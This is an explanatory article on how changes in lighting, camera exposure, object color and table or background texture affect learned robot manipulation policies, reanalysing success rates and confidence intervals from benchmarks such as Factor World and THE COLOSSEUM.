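# How lighting, exposure and background texture affect robot manipulation policies

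## What light, exposure and surface texture do to a robot's camera image

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into robot arm movements. It might put a spoon on a towel or stack three cubes. Researchers usually record its training data and test it in the same room, with the same lamps and table. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed in *THE COLOSSEUM* that most published evaluations stay about this close to the training setup.

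Conditions in kitchens and workshops are less constant. Daylight changes, and people switch on desk lamps or buy new tablecloths. Several research groups have deliberately made such changes, in simulators and on real robots, and counted how often the policy still finished its task. Their results differ on which changes matter most. One interpretation is that policies still work after a shift in color but fail when the light comes from a new direction. Judging that claim requires knowing how each change alters the image's pixel values and how uncertain a success rate from twenty attempts is.

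### Two kinds of policy

Almost all the policies in these experiments learn from demonstrations. A person or a script steers the arm through the task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. For a policy that also takes instructions, each demonstration includes a sentence naming the goal, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes. The policy then learns to predict the recorded action from the images. If a shadow was beside the object in every demonstration, nothing in this training objective separates the two.

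A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on images and text from the internet, then trained further on robot data. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Software first scales the camera image to 224 × 224 pixels. Two pretrained vision encoders turn patches of the image into vectors, a small network maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model outputs seven numbers that set the motion of the arm and gripper. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own token, so the model predicts actions the same way it predicts words. *OpenVLA* reports that the vision encoders needed retraining for robot control, even though freezing them might have better preserved what they had learned from the variety of images on the internet.

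A diffusion policy produces a short sequence of actions by removing noise from random numbers. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, wrote one refinement step as

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is the action sequence with $k$ denoising steps left, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is a network that estimates the noise in it, $O$ is a compact summary of the latest camera images, and a preset schedule supplies $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$. During training, the network receives recorded actions with noise added and learns to predict that noise. In use, the robot carries out the first part of the denoised sequence, takes new images and starts again. The scene's appearance can affect the motion only through $O$. In the original version, each camera has its own encoder, a standard image network that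 starts from random weights, so everything it learns about how a cup looks comes from the demonstrations. OpenVLA differs in this respect, so a lighting result for one kind of policy is only weak evidence about the other.

The categories also overlap. Many current VLAs keep the pretrained vision-language model but generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, a closely related method (*OpenEAI-Platform*, 2026). How a policy responds to light and color probably depends more on how its vision encoder was trained than on how it generates actions.

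### How much a success rate can prove

A rollout is one attempt at the task, which the experimenter scores as success or failure. The usual analysis treats rollouts as independent tosses of a biased coin. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) does so, and there the operator resets and randomizes the real scene before every attempt. The unknown is the coin's bias, the policy's true success rate, and a 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment it would contain that rate. For $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval runs between

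$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

These intervals are wide. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates them for ten trials, where five successes are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%, and ten successes with a rate as low as 72%. The intervals are still wide at twenty rollouts, a common number on real robots. In *SuperSuit* (2026), 13 successes out of 20 give an interval of 43% to 82%. If the same policy then succeeded 9 times out of 20 under a new lamp, the interval would be 26% to 66%, and chance alone could easily produce the drop from 65% to 45%.

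A success rate reported without its trial count gives no indication of how uncertain it is. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). The Wilson intervals, 61–94% and 41–83%, overlap widely. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), estimating a single success rate to within ten points either way takes about 100 real rollouts in the worst case. Comparing two conditions takes fewer rollouts if the experimenter pairs them, placing the objects on the same marks under both conditions, and looks at the pairs where the outcomes differ. Then 57 pairs are typically enough to detect a twenty-point difference. This design suits lighting experiments well because the experimenter can put the objects back and change only the lamps.

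The interval covers only chance variation between rollouts. SuperSuit trained each policy once and reported the best of three saved versions, and it notes that this choice biases the reported rates upward. Doing the same in a lighting study would be worse, because picking the version that happened to do best under the training lamps inflates the success rate under those lamps but not under new ones, so part of the measured drop comes from the selection.

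### When the picture changes and the task does not

An appearance change alters how the scene looks but does not change which actions are correct. If a yellow lamp replaces a white one, the cube stays in the same place and the same grasp picks it up. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Pumacay and colleagues express it with $x$ for the policy's input and $y$ for the action. The distribution of inputs differs between training and test, $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$, but the right action for a given input stays the same, $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$.

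The definition does not apply to every change in object or light color. If the instruction is "pick up the red cube" and the experimenter paints the cube green, the task has changed too. The second condition also assumes that the image still contains what the policy needs. Under pure red light, a green cube reflects almost nothing and may be invisible against a black table. If it is, no policy could find it with that camera, and it would be unfair to count the failure as a lack of robustness.

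### From lamp to pixel

The simplest useful model of an image assumes matte surfaces, which scatter light evenly in all directions, so that their brightness doesn't depend on where the camera stands. For one color channel $c$ (red, green or blue), the recorded value at a pixel is

$$I_c = e \cdot \rho_c \cdot \ell_c \cdot \cos\theta$$

The exposure $e$ is how much of the incoming light the camera records, which depends on shutter time, aperture and gain. The surface color $\rho_c$ is the fraction of light in color channel $c$ that the surface reflects. The light color $\ell_c$ is the strength of the lamp's light in that channel when it reaches the surface, and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and the line perpendicular to the surface. $\cos\theta$ is 1 where the surface squarely faces the lamp and close to zero where the light only grazes it. A surface that faces away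 gets no light from the lamp. The resulting variation in brightness across an object is called shading.

The term $\ell_c$ includes the effect of distance to the light source. In the version of the formula in *A unified approach to the well-posedness of some non-Lambertian models in Shape-from-Shading* (2016), brightness falls with the square of that distance. Moving a desk lamp around a table therefore tends to change the light's intensity as well as its direction, unless someone measures the intensity and corrects it.

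The three-channel model is itself a simplification. A full account, as in *Multi-color balance for color constancy* (2021), multiplies the light's spectrum, the surface's reflectance and the camera's sensitivity at each wavelength, then sums the products. Because the result depends on the whole spectrum, two fabrics that match in daylight can look different under an LED. The three-channel model is good enough for most of what follows.

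Cameras usually adjust two of these quantities automatically. Automatic exposure changes $e$ to keep the image's brightness steady. White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors to cancel the tint of the light, roughly as human vision does when paper looks white both at noon and by candlelight.

The formula still lacks shadows and highlights. A cast shadow is the dark area where the arm or an object blocks a lamp, so that lamp adds no light there. A specular highlight is the bright spot where a shiny surface mirrors the lamp. On plastic, the highlight is mostly the color of the lamp, whatever the color of the plastic. Unlike matte shading, highlights depend on the camera's position, so in images from a camera on the robot's wrist, they slide over an object as the gripper approaches.

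### Light adds up, ordinary pixel values do not

With several lamps, the contributions simply add:

$$I_c = e\,\rho_c \sum_i s_i\,\ell_{i,c}\cos\theta_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if lamp $i$ reaches the surface and 0 if something blocks it or the surface faces away. Additivity also holds for highlights and for light that bounces off a wall first, although this formula leaves both out. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLight*, built a dataset on this property. They had a robot repeat the same motion under different lamps and blended the recordings to create lighting that they had never set up.

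The blending works only with linear images, in which pixel values are proportional to the light. Jin and colleagues used 16-bit raw data from the sensor. When they averaged ordinary PNG files, the result differed from a real photograph taken under the combined light.

One reason is clipping, in which light outside the camera's range is recorded as 0 or 255, the lowest and highest values in an ordinary image. *Online Photometric Calibration for Auto Exposure Video for Realtime Visual Odometry* (2017) includes this effect in its camera model. If one face of a box is five times as bright as its neighbor, raising the exposure until the brighter face would exceed 255 shrinks that ratio in the image, and no later correction can recover it.

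The other reason is gamma encoding. A camera typically raises the linear value to a power of about 1/2.2, so that more of its 256 levels fall where human eyes notice differences. A surface that receives 20% of the maximum from one lamp then has a pixel value of about 123. Adding a second, equal lamp doubles the linear value to 40% but raises the pixel value only to 168, whereas adding the two images would give 245. Cameras also apply white balance, tone mapping and compression, and *A General Albedo Recovery Approach for Aerial Photogrammetric Images through Inverse Rendering* (2024) recommends raw files for calculations with light. Robot policies mostly receive encoded images. With a pure power curve, if the light on every surface falls by the same factor, all the encoded values still fall by a common factor.

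### A 5 cm cube under one lamp

Suppose a gray 5 cm cube sits on a table, and a single distant white lamp squarely faces one of its sides. By the formula, halving the lamp's blue output halves the blue value on the cube's top, its lit side and the table. In the encoded image, blue falls to about 73% of its former value, say from 200 to 146. The whole scene turns yellowish, but the ratio between the top and the lit side stays the same in every channel, and the shadow keeps its outline. A white balance that doubles the blue channel would undo the change in the linear image, apart from noise.

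With the blue restored, lowering the lamp dims the top of the cube, brightens the side facing the lamp and lengthens the shadow. The light reaching the top is proportional to the sine of the lamp's elevation, and the light reaching the facing side is proportional to the cosine. The shadow's length is 5 cm divided by the tangent of the elevation.

| Lamp elevation | Top | Facing side | Top-to-side ratio | Shadow length |
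|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 5.7 | 0.9 cm |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 5.0 cm |
| 20° | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 13.7 cm |

When the light is 80 degrees above horizontal, the top of the cube is 5.7 times as bright as the side facing the light, which creates a strong edge between them. At 45 degrees the two faces are equally bright, and on a cube of one color the edge disappears. At 20 degrees the edge returns, but the side is now brighter than the top. Camera settings cannot undo this change. If automatic exposure brightens the 45-degree image until the top looks as it did at 80 degrees, the side becomes 5.7 times as bright as it was at 80 degrees.

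When a camera looks straight down on a one-meter-wide table and captures it in an image 224 pixels wide, the cube measures about 11 pixels across, and its shadow grows from 2 pixels to 31.

Brightness differences are smaller in real rooms, because light from the ceiling and walls fills in the darker areas. If this background light adds a fifth of the lamp's full strength to every surface, the ratio at 80 degrees drops from 5.7 to about 3.2, and at 45 degrees the shadowed part of the table keeps 22% of the brightness of the table around it. Background light also affects the blue example, because a color change preserves the ratios only when it affects all the light in the room equally. If only the lamp loses blue and the background stays white, the shadow keeps its blue while everything around it yellows, and no single white balance setting corrects both.

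### New tablecloths, walls and object colors

To a first approximation, changing a surface changes only $\rho_c$ and leaves the lamp, the angles and the shadow's outline the same. A plain new tablecloth multiplies a large part of the image by a new set of three numbers, one per color channel. It also changes the contrast between the table and the objects on it, so a white cup that stood out on dark wood may barely show on a white cloth. Shadows keep their relative darkness but can be hard to see on a dark cloth. With the lamp at 45 degrees and the background light from above, a cloth that reflects 80% of the light has a linear value of 0.73 in the open and 0.16 in the shadow, while a cloth that reflects 5% has values of 0.045 and 0.01.

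Unlike a plain cloth, a patterned one adds edges to the image. In a small patch of pixels alone, a dark stripe in the weave can look the same as the edge of a shadow or of a flat object. The image records only the product of surface color and shading, which *PIE-Net* (2022) and similar methods try to separate.

Changing the wall behind the workspace may alter much of the image from a fixed third-person camera that views the whole scene, but none of the image from a wrist camera that points down at the table. Recoloring the object changes the fewest pixels. The 5 cm cube in the overhead view covers about 125 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.25%. The grasp depends on those pixels, so the share of the image that changes is a poor guide to how much the change harms the policy.

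Changing the color of a tablecloth can also change how the objects on it look. A red cloth reflects some red light onto their lower sides. A very dark cloth can make automatic exposure brighten the entire image, including the objects, in which case a test of table color is also a test of exposure.

### What a simulator's renderer leaves out

Many lighting tests take place in simulation, where a renderer computes the image from a model of the scene. Renderers differ in how much of the physics above they include. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the common benchmarks in *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation*. They found that LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, has neither natural soft shadows nor proper specular highlights, while ManiSkill and RoboTwin have at least limited support for both. SimplerEnv pastes simulated objects onto a photograph of a real scene, so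 its objects cast no proper shadows on the table.

Only a lamp with some width casts soft shadows. Near the shadow's edge, the object hides only part of the lamp, so the table fades from dark to light. With a lamp 30 cm across and about 1.5 m away, the shadow of the cube's top edge fades over roughly 1 cm. A point-like simulated lamp casts a shadow with a sharp edge.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether policies respond to shadows and highlights. In 100 simulated trials of putting a spoon on a towel, a VLA succeeded in 12% without shadows, 0% with hard shadows and 49% with soft ones, compared with 42% on the real robot. In a second task, removing the highlights from a metal pot cut the rate of placing an eggplant in it from 90% to 10%, although the arm grasped the eggplant every time. The differences in the shadow test are far too large to be chance. Both results suggest that the policy had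 come to rely on shadows and highlights to judge depth and shape. Moving the light in a simulator with hard shadows, or with none, is therefore not equivalent to moving a lamp in a real room.

Simulated camera images are also too clean. According to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, simple real-time renderers omit lens flare, color fringes and the distortion that arises when a sensor reads out its rows one after another. Many simulators also add sensor noise of constant strength, whereas real noise varies with light, temperature and camera motion.

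A real camera's colors can vary even when its settings are fixed. *SimWeaver* (2026) measured three cameras of the same model with exposure, gain and white balance locked at the same values. On white surfaces, the difference between the red and green channels varied by about 39 units out of 255 across the cameras, and one camera's red channel moved by 29 units within five seconds. The simulator's images were also 7 to 10% brighter than the real ones. The team trained policies on simulated images with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (color jitter), with ranges chosen to cover those measurements. These policies averaged 91% success on five real tasks with cloth and bags. Without the image augmentation, the policies failed all 23 trials on every task. The team switched off all the changes together, so color drift may account for only part of the failures.

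## Factor World: new tables, walls and lamps on a real robot

By 2023, researchers knew that manipulation policies often fail in unfamiliar places, but they could rarely tell which difference was responsible. A policy might do worse in a new kitchen because the countertop looked different or because it was higher. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed one property of the scene at a time and measured how much each change hurt performance. They did this on a real robot and in Factor World, a simulated benchmark they built for the study.

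### Six objects and twenty scenes

The real robot had one arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper, a wheeled base and cameras in its head. It stood at a cabinet with an acrylic wall behind it and was told which of six objects, such as a Pepsi can or a bag of chips, to pick up from among other objects.

The policy used RT-1's architecture, a transformer that takes the last six camera images and the instruction and outputs ten movement values, binned like OpenVLA's. RT-1 is older than the VLAs described above, and its transformer learns only from robot data, though its image encoder starts from weights trained on labeled photographs. The policy learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded on three tables in three locations.

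Xie and colleagues changed the table texture by covering the cabinet top with patterned paper, without changing its height. They changed the background by putting the same kinds of paper on the acrylic wall. They changed the lighting using bright LED lamps with colored filters, which tinted the scene and cast new shadows. They also swapped the surrounding objects ("distractors") and turned the robot's head to give the camera a new angle.

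Each scene got twelve rollouts, two per object, with the objects shuffled in between. The study's total of 1,440 real rollouts matches six trained policies in twenty scenes each. For the main policy, the published percentages correspond to these counts, with Wilson intervals computed from them:

| Change | New scenes | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
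| None | – | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 65–99% | – |
| Background | 3 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 75–96% | 2.8 |
| Lighting | 2 | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 64–93% | 8.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 65–90% | 11.1 |
| Table texture | 3 | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 37–68% | 38.9 |
| Camera angle | 2 | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 28–65% | 45.8 |

### The generalization gap

The last column is what Xie and colleagues call the generalization gap. For a changed factor $F$ it is

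$$\text{gap}_F = P_T - P_F$$

where $P_T$ is the success rate in the training environments and $P_F$ is the rate after the change. For table texture, $P_T$ is 91.7% and $P_F$ is 52.8%, so the gap is 38.9 points.

A small gap is unreliable because $P_T$ comes from only twelve rollouts. One more failure in the original scene would have lowered $P_T$ to 83.3% and reduced the lighting gap to zero. The order of the factors would not have changed, since every gap is calculated from the same $P_T$.

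The data support a division into two groups better than a full ranking. The intervals for background and table texture don't overlap, and those for lighting and table texture barely do. The order among background, lighting and distractors could easily be due to chance. Two lamp arrangements are also a very small sample of the ways to light a cabinet, and a third arrangement might have done much more harm.

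The filtered lamps changed both the color and the direction of the light, so the lighting result also can't separate their effects. Policies succeeded in 20 of 24 rollouts, which would be surprising if every new light direction made them fail. But Xie and colleagues don't report the lamps' angles or the illuminance, and the ordinary office light may have largely filled in the new shadows.

### The same test in simulation

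Factor World has 19 tasks and 11 adjustable properties. Xie and colleagues used seven of the properties and three of the tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between two bins, and opening a door. A scripted expert supplied 2,000 demonstrations for the first task and 1,000 for each of the others. The demonstrations came from 5, 20, 50 or 100 training environments, each with a random combination of textures, light, objects, camera position and table position. The policy was far simpler than RT-1, with four convolutional layers and 84 × 84 pixel input images. For each property, the researchers tested the policy on 100 new values and averaged the results over the three tasks and five training runs.

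The largest gap fell from about 40 points with five training environments to below 10 with 100. Changes in lighting, distractors and backgrounds were again easier than changes in table texture and camera position. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and moving or raising the table was about as hard as giving it a new texture.

The simulated lighting test was narrower than the real one. It varied the strength of the ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, and the strength of the diffuse light, which produces the shading, each between 0.2 and 0.8. These settings change how bright the scene is and how distinct the shaded sides are, but they don't change the lamp's position.

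The lighting test was also easier than the texture tests in one respect. The new textures came from 81 images that the researchers kept out of training, while the training and test light levels came from the same range. A policy trained in 100 environments had therefore probably been trained on light levels close to any in the test. This explains at most part of why lighting looked easy, because the training and test camera positions also came from a single range and still proved hard.

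### Why the table matters more than the wall

The same patterned paper caused a 39-point drop on the cabinet top and a 3-point drop on the wall, perhaps because of where it appeared in the image. The cabinet top surrounds the objects in the robot's view, so patterned paper there adds new contrasts and edges along their outlines. Paper on the wall changes nothing along those outlines if the camera sees the objects against the cabinet top.

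Another possible explanation is the training data. Xie and colleagues note that the real demonstrations contained a lot of background variety, but they came from only three tables. A policy trained on such data has more opportunity to learn to ignore the wall than to ignore the tabletop.

Both explanations are probably partly right. In simulation, each training environment added one table texture and one floor texture from the same pool of images, so the policy saw equal variety in both. New tables were still harder than new backgrounds, which favors the explanation based on position. However, backgrounds were harder than lighting and distractors in simulation, but on the real robot they were the easiest change of all. Xie and colleagues attribute that difference to the variety of backgrounds in the real data.

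### Two changes at once

Xie and colleagues also tested whether two changes together do more harm than the worse of them alone. On the real robot, new table paper alone gave 52.8% success (19 of 36). New table paper with a new background gave 55.6% (20 of 36), and new table paper with new distractors gave 50.0% (18 of 36).

For the simulation they measured the relative difference from the harder change,

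$$\frac{P_{\text{both}}}{P_{\text{harder}}} - 1$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the success rate with the two changes together and $P_{\text{harder}}$ is the rate with only the more harmful one. By this measure the real pairs come to +5% and −5%. In 16 of the 21 simulated pairs, the value lay between −6% and +6%. Two of the other five pairs, object texture with distractors and light with distractors, were easier than the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can mostly study and fix the factors separately.

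The real-robot evidence for this is weak. Table paper alone left 58% of the original successes, and distractors alone left 88%. If these proportional effects were independent, the two together would lower the success rate to about 46%, or 17 successes in 36 rollouts. If the distractors did no further harm, the expected number would be 19. With both changes, the robot succeeded 18 times, and 36 rollouts are too few to distinguish the two cases.

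Factor World never changed table texture and lighting together on the real robot. This is a limitation because the table's color affects how visible shadows are, so the effect of moving a lamp could depend on the table under it.

### Crops, color jitter and more data

Xie and colleagues trained the policy in the table above with two kinds of random image changes. The first was cropping, which shifts the view slightly, and the second combined color jitter, noise and blanked-out patches. They also trained versions with only one kind, or neither.

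On the real robot, cropping helped most with new camera angles and new table textures. The researchers expected the improvement with camera angles but were surprised by the one with textures. One possible reason is that cropping shifts where fixed features such as the cabinet's edge appear in the image, so the policy relies on them less. Color jitter also improved results with new table textures, and in simulation it helped with new textures on the objects, table and background.

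Even with both kinds of augmentation, success on new table paper was only 52.8%. Jitter recolors the whole image, so it never changes the table without also changing the can on it, and it adds no pattern. Its effect is much more like that of a tinted lamp, so the 83.3% success rate under colored lamps is weak evidence of how a policy trained without jitter would do under them.

In simulation, Xie and colleagues also tested policies built on two pretrained image encoders: CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and R3M, which learned from videos of people. These policies did well in the training environments but much worse under many of the changes. On new object textures, CLIP did better than an encoder trained from scratch. The policies were small, so the result doesn't carry over directly to VLAs, but it is a reason not to assume that pretraining on internet images is enough to make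 a policy robust.

Only 35.2% of the real demonstrations came from the same setting as the test. The rest showed other tasks and places, such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser. When Xie and colleagues trained the policy without the rest, it did about as well in the original scene but considerably worse after the changes.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the full dataset was almost three times as large. The researchers therefore trained another policy on a random sample of the full dataset, as large as the matching part. If the sample kept the full dataset's proportions, only about 14,000 of its roughly 40,000 demonstrations came from the test setting. For most changes, this policy did about as well as the one trained only on matching data, but with new distractors it reached 44.4%, while the matching-only policy reached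 75.0%. So adding varied demonstrations to the matching ones clearly improved results, but replacing matching demonstrations with varied ones gained little.

### A patterned tablecloth and newer VLAs

By 2026, new methods for training VLAs often came with a small robustness test on a real robot. Two of these tests changed the background and the light separately. In both, the researchers tested their own method against competing methods that they had trained and run themselves. They therefore had a greater interest in the outcome than Xie and colleagues, who compared conditions more than methods.

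In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA partly on videos of people, with a training step meant to represent motion and discard irrelevant changes in the scene. A two-armed robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras had to put a doll in a box and close the lid. The paper compared CLAP-RF, the version that generates actions by flow matching, with π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, and with UniVLA, another VLA trained partly on videos.

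What Zhang and colleagues call a background change was a patterned tablecloth, which in Factor World would count as a table texture. Their lighting change altered the intensity and the color temperature (how yellowish or bluish white light looks) together. In the third test they replaced the doll with an unfamiliar object or added distractors. The success rates for the final step, closing the lid, were:

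| Policy | Original | Patterned tablecloth | New light | New object | Mean of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP-RF | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| π0.5 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 56.7% |
| π0 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 46.7% |
| UniVLA | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |

The means make CLAP-RF look much more robust than the evidence supports. UniVLA trails it by 53 points under the changes, but it already trailed by 40 points in the original scene. The generalization gap was zero for CLAP-RF, 3.3 points for π0.5, and 13.3 points for both π0 and UniVLA.

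The mean also excludes the earlier step of putting the doll in the box, where the new light lowered CLAP-RF from 90% to 70% while π0.5 stayed at 80%.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials per model on this task in the original scene. They don't report the number of trials in the changed scenes, but every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with ten trials per scene. If those scenes also had ten trials each, CLAP-RF closed the lid in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 17 of 30. Their confidence intervals, 52–83% and 39–73%, overlap widely, and only UniVLA is clearly behind.

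Adding up the four policies' results allows a slightly better comparison of the changes. On the same assumption, the policies put the doll in the box 32 times out of 40 in the original scene, 29 times on the patterned cloth and 26 times under the new light. Success was lower under the new light than on the cloth, the reverse of the order on the 2023 robot, but a difference of three rollouts out of 40 is weak evidence for either order.

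The size of the tablecloth effect is more striking, at about 8 points compared with 39 in 2023. Newer VLAs may cope better with unfamiliar tables, but the newer test used only one cloth, possibly a mild one, and the task, cameras and training data also differed.

### Folding clothes and stacking plates

In *PF-RL*, Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) improved π0.5 with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from its own attempts. Their method scores each movement by how much closer it brings the task to completion. They tested it on a two-armed robot in four tasks: folding clothes, stacking plates, putting blocks in a bucket, and filling a vase and arranging flowers in it. For each task they changed the objects, background and light separately, and ran 20 rollouts per setting. The baselines included plain π0.5 and Evo-RL, an openly available reinforcement learning method.

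| Task and policy | Original | New objects | New background | New light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, π0.5 | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Folding, Evo-RL | 90% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Folding, PF-RL | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Stacking, π0.5 | 70% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Stacking, Evo-RL | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Stacking, PF-RL | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

PF-RL had the highest rate in every column. Qing and colleagues reported the policy saved at the end of training rather than the best of several, which avoids one source of inflated results. But they trained each real-robot policy only once, so part of PF-RL's lead could come from a lucky training run.

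A better policy is not necessarily more robust. In folding, Evo-RL beat π0.5 by 15 points in the original scene. Under the new light, Evo-RL lost 25 points and π0.5 lost 20, which left Evo-RL 10 points ahead.

Folding success fell more under new light, while stacking success fell more with a new background. Across the three policies, folding succeeded 52 times out of 60 in the original scene, 48 times with a new background and 41 times under new light. Stacking succeeded 51 times in the original scene, 45 times with a new background and 48 times under new light. One camera looked straight down and the other two were on the wrists, so most of the visible background was probably the tabletop.

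One plausible reason for the difference is that folding depends more on light than lifting a plate does, because a shirt has no fixed outline and its folds appear in the image largely as shading. But Qing and colleagues also trained the policies differently. One policy learned only folding, from 200 demonstrations, while another learned stacking and two other tasks, from 100 demonstrations of each, and this wider training may have made it less sensitive to light. They describe the lighting change only as substantial, without giving a direction, color or illuminance, so the result does not show which property of the new light made folding harder.

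π0.5 took part in both 2026 tests. New light cost it 20 points in folding, 5 in stacking and 10 in closing the lid of the box. A new background or tablecloth cost it 5, 15 and 0 points on the same three tasks. Each of these losses amounts to four rollouts or fewer.

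## The COLOSSEUM benchmarks: object color and light color

Tests on real robots rarely go beyond a few dozen rollouts per change. A simulator can run thousands, and it can change one property of a scene without altering anything else. THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay et al., 2024) is a simulated benchmark that recolors objects, tables and lamps and measures how often trained policies still succeed. The policies it tested are older than today's VLAs, but a second version, from 2026, includes a VLA.

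### Twenty tasks and fourteen changes

The benchmark takes 20 tasks from RLBench, an older collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, moving a clothes hanger or stacking cups. Pumacay and colleagues defined 14 changes. Six alter the color, texture or size of either the object the robot handles or the "receiver", an object it acts on indirectly, such as the rack for a wine bottle. The others are light color, table color, table texture, wall texture, distractors, camera position, friction and mass. New colors come from a list of 20 and new textures from a set of 213.

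The policies learned from 100 scripted demonstrations per task, none of which contained these changes. Pumacay and colleagues ran 25 rollouts for each combination of task and change, except combinations that made no sense or that the simulator could not produce.

The COLOSSEUM compared five models, none of which is a VLA or a diffusion policy. PerAct and RVT are 3D models that use four cameras to record depth as well as color. PerAct divides a cubic meter of workspace into cells 1 cm wide. It stores each cell's color and whether anything is there, and it picks the cell the gripper should move to next. RVT merges the images into a cloud of colored points, renders that cloud from new viewpoints and marks the next gripper position in those views.

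R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP are 2D models. They pass color images without depth through a frozen pretrained encoder, and only a small network on top is trained. The fifth model, VoxPoser, uses a language model to write code that steers the arm, and it is not trained on demonstrations.

### What each change cost

Pumacay and colleagues reported that single changes lowered success by 30 to 50% in relative terms, and that all the changes together lowered it by at least 75%. They named distractors, the color of the handled object and lighting as the most harmful changes. Their appendix lists the success rate for every task, and averaging those rates over the 20 tasks gives a more detailed comparison for the two 3D models:

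| Change | PerAct | Difference (points) | RVT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | – | 43.6% | – |
| Color of handled object | 24.0% | −10.5 | 26.0% | −17.6 |
| Distractors | 27.1% | −7.4 | 18.8% | −24.8 |
| Light color | 29.1% | −5.4 | 34.0% | −9.6 |
| Table color | 30.4% | −4.1 | 30.0% | −13.6 |
| Table texture | 23.2% | −11.3 | 45.2% | +1.6 |
| Wall texture | 33.5% | −1.0 | 46.4% | +2.8 |

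Each average comes from 500 rollouts, so chance variation between rollouts could shift each difference by only about 4 points either way. Changing the object color or adding distractors clearly hurt both models, while new walls didn't hurt either one.

Lighting changes reduced PerAct's successes by 16% and RVT's by 22%, both less than the 30 to 50% range in the published summary. They had a smaller effect than new table texture on PerAct and a smaller effect than new table color on RVT. Part of the discrepancy with the summary may arise because Pumacay and colleagues averaged percentage changes across tasks and included the two 2D models.

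Changing the table texture cut PerAct's successes by a third but did not reduce RVT's. RVT's way of rendering the scene may make it less sensitive to patterns, but Pumacay and colleagues trained each model only once, and a second training run might have produced different results.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Under new light colors, RVT did worse on ten tasks, better on seven and the same on three. Its success at moving the hanger fell from 80% to zero, and that one task accounts for 4 of the 9.6 points it lost on average. Its success at stacking cups rose from zero to 40%, or from none to ten in 25 rollouts, which is too big a change to be luck. Perhaps some of the new colors made the cups look more like something RVT had learned to handle.

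The results for object color are just as uneven. Recoloring the basketball made no real difference to either 3D model, but recoloring the hoop cut RVT's success rate from 84% to 4%. RVT could presumably still pick up the ball but no longer locate the hoop. Changing the drawer's color reduced both models' success rates to zero, from 28% for PerAct and 64% for RVT. An average drop of 10 or 18 points is therefore a poor predictor of the drop for any single object.

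With every change applied at once, PerAct succeeded in about 7% of rollouts. The changes could produce a rate this low without making each other worse. If object color, light, table texture, distractors and walls each independently removed their own share of PerAct's successes, about 10% would be left, and the combined test also included other changes.

Pumacay and colleagues also trained a PerAct model on demonstrations that contained all the changes. Its success rate in the combined test was 21.1 percentage points higher than the original model's, but still below the 34.5% that the original model achieved in unchanged scenes. They concluded that the changes also make the tasks harder. Another possible reason for the gap is that the new model had to learn a much more varied set of scenes from the same 100 demonstrations per task.

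### Three lamps that change color but never move

The Colosseum documentation defines "light color" as a change to the color of the lights in the scene. The simulated scene has three directional lamps, which cast parallel rays. For each test, the software draws random red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 and gives all three lamps that color without moving them.

As with the cube under the lamp that lost its blue, changing the light's color leaves the pattern of shadows and shading the same. A white balance could in principle undo the change, unless a channel falls so low that the image no longer records differences in it. The depth measurements also stay the same, because a simulator computes depth from the geometry. So any performance PerAct and RVT lost was due to the colors looking different.

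Many of the tints must have been strong. If the three values are independent and equally likely anywhere in the range, about 27% of draws have at least one channel below a tenth of the upper limit. Light with almost no blue is far outside what a household lamp produces.

The change probably also dims the scene, but it is unclear by how much because Pumacay and colleagues don't give the lamps' normal values. If the normal lamps are white with a value of 0.5 in each channel, no draw can brighten the scene, and the average draw halves the light. If the normal values are 1, the average draw leaves a quarter of the light. The draws would brighten the scene about as often as they darken it only if the normal values are near 0.25. A policy that fails under "light color" could therefore be failing because the light is dim.

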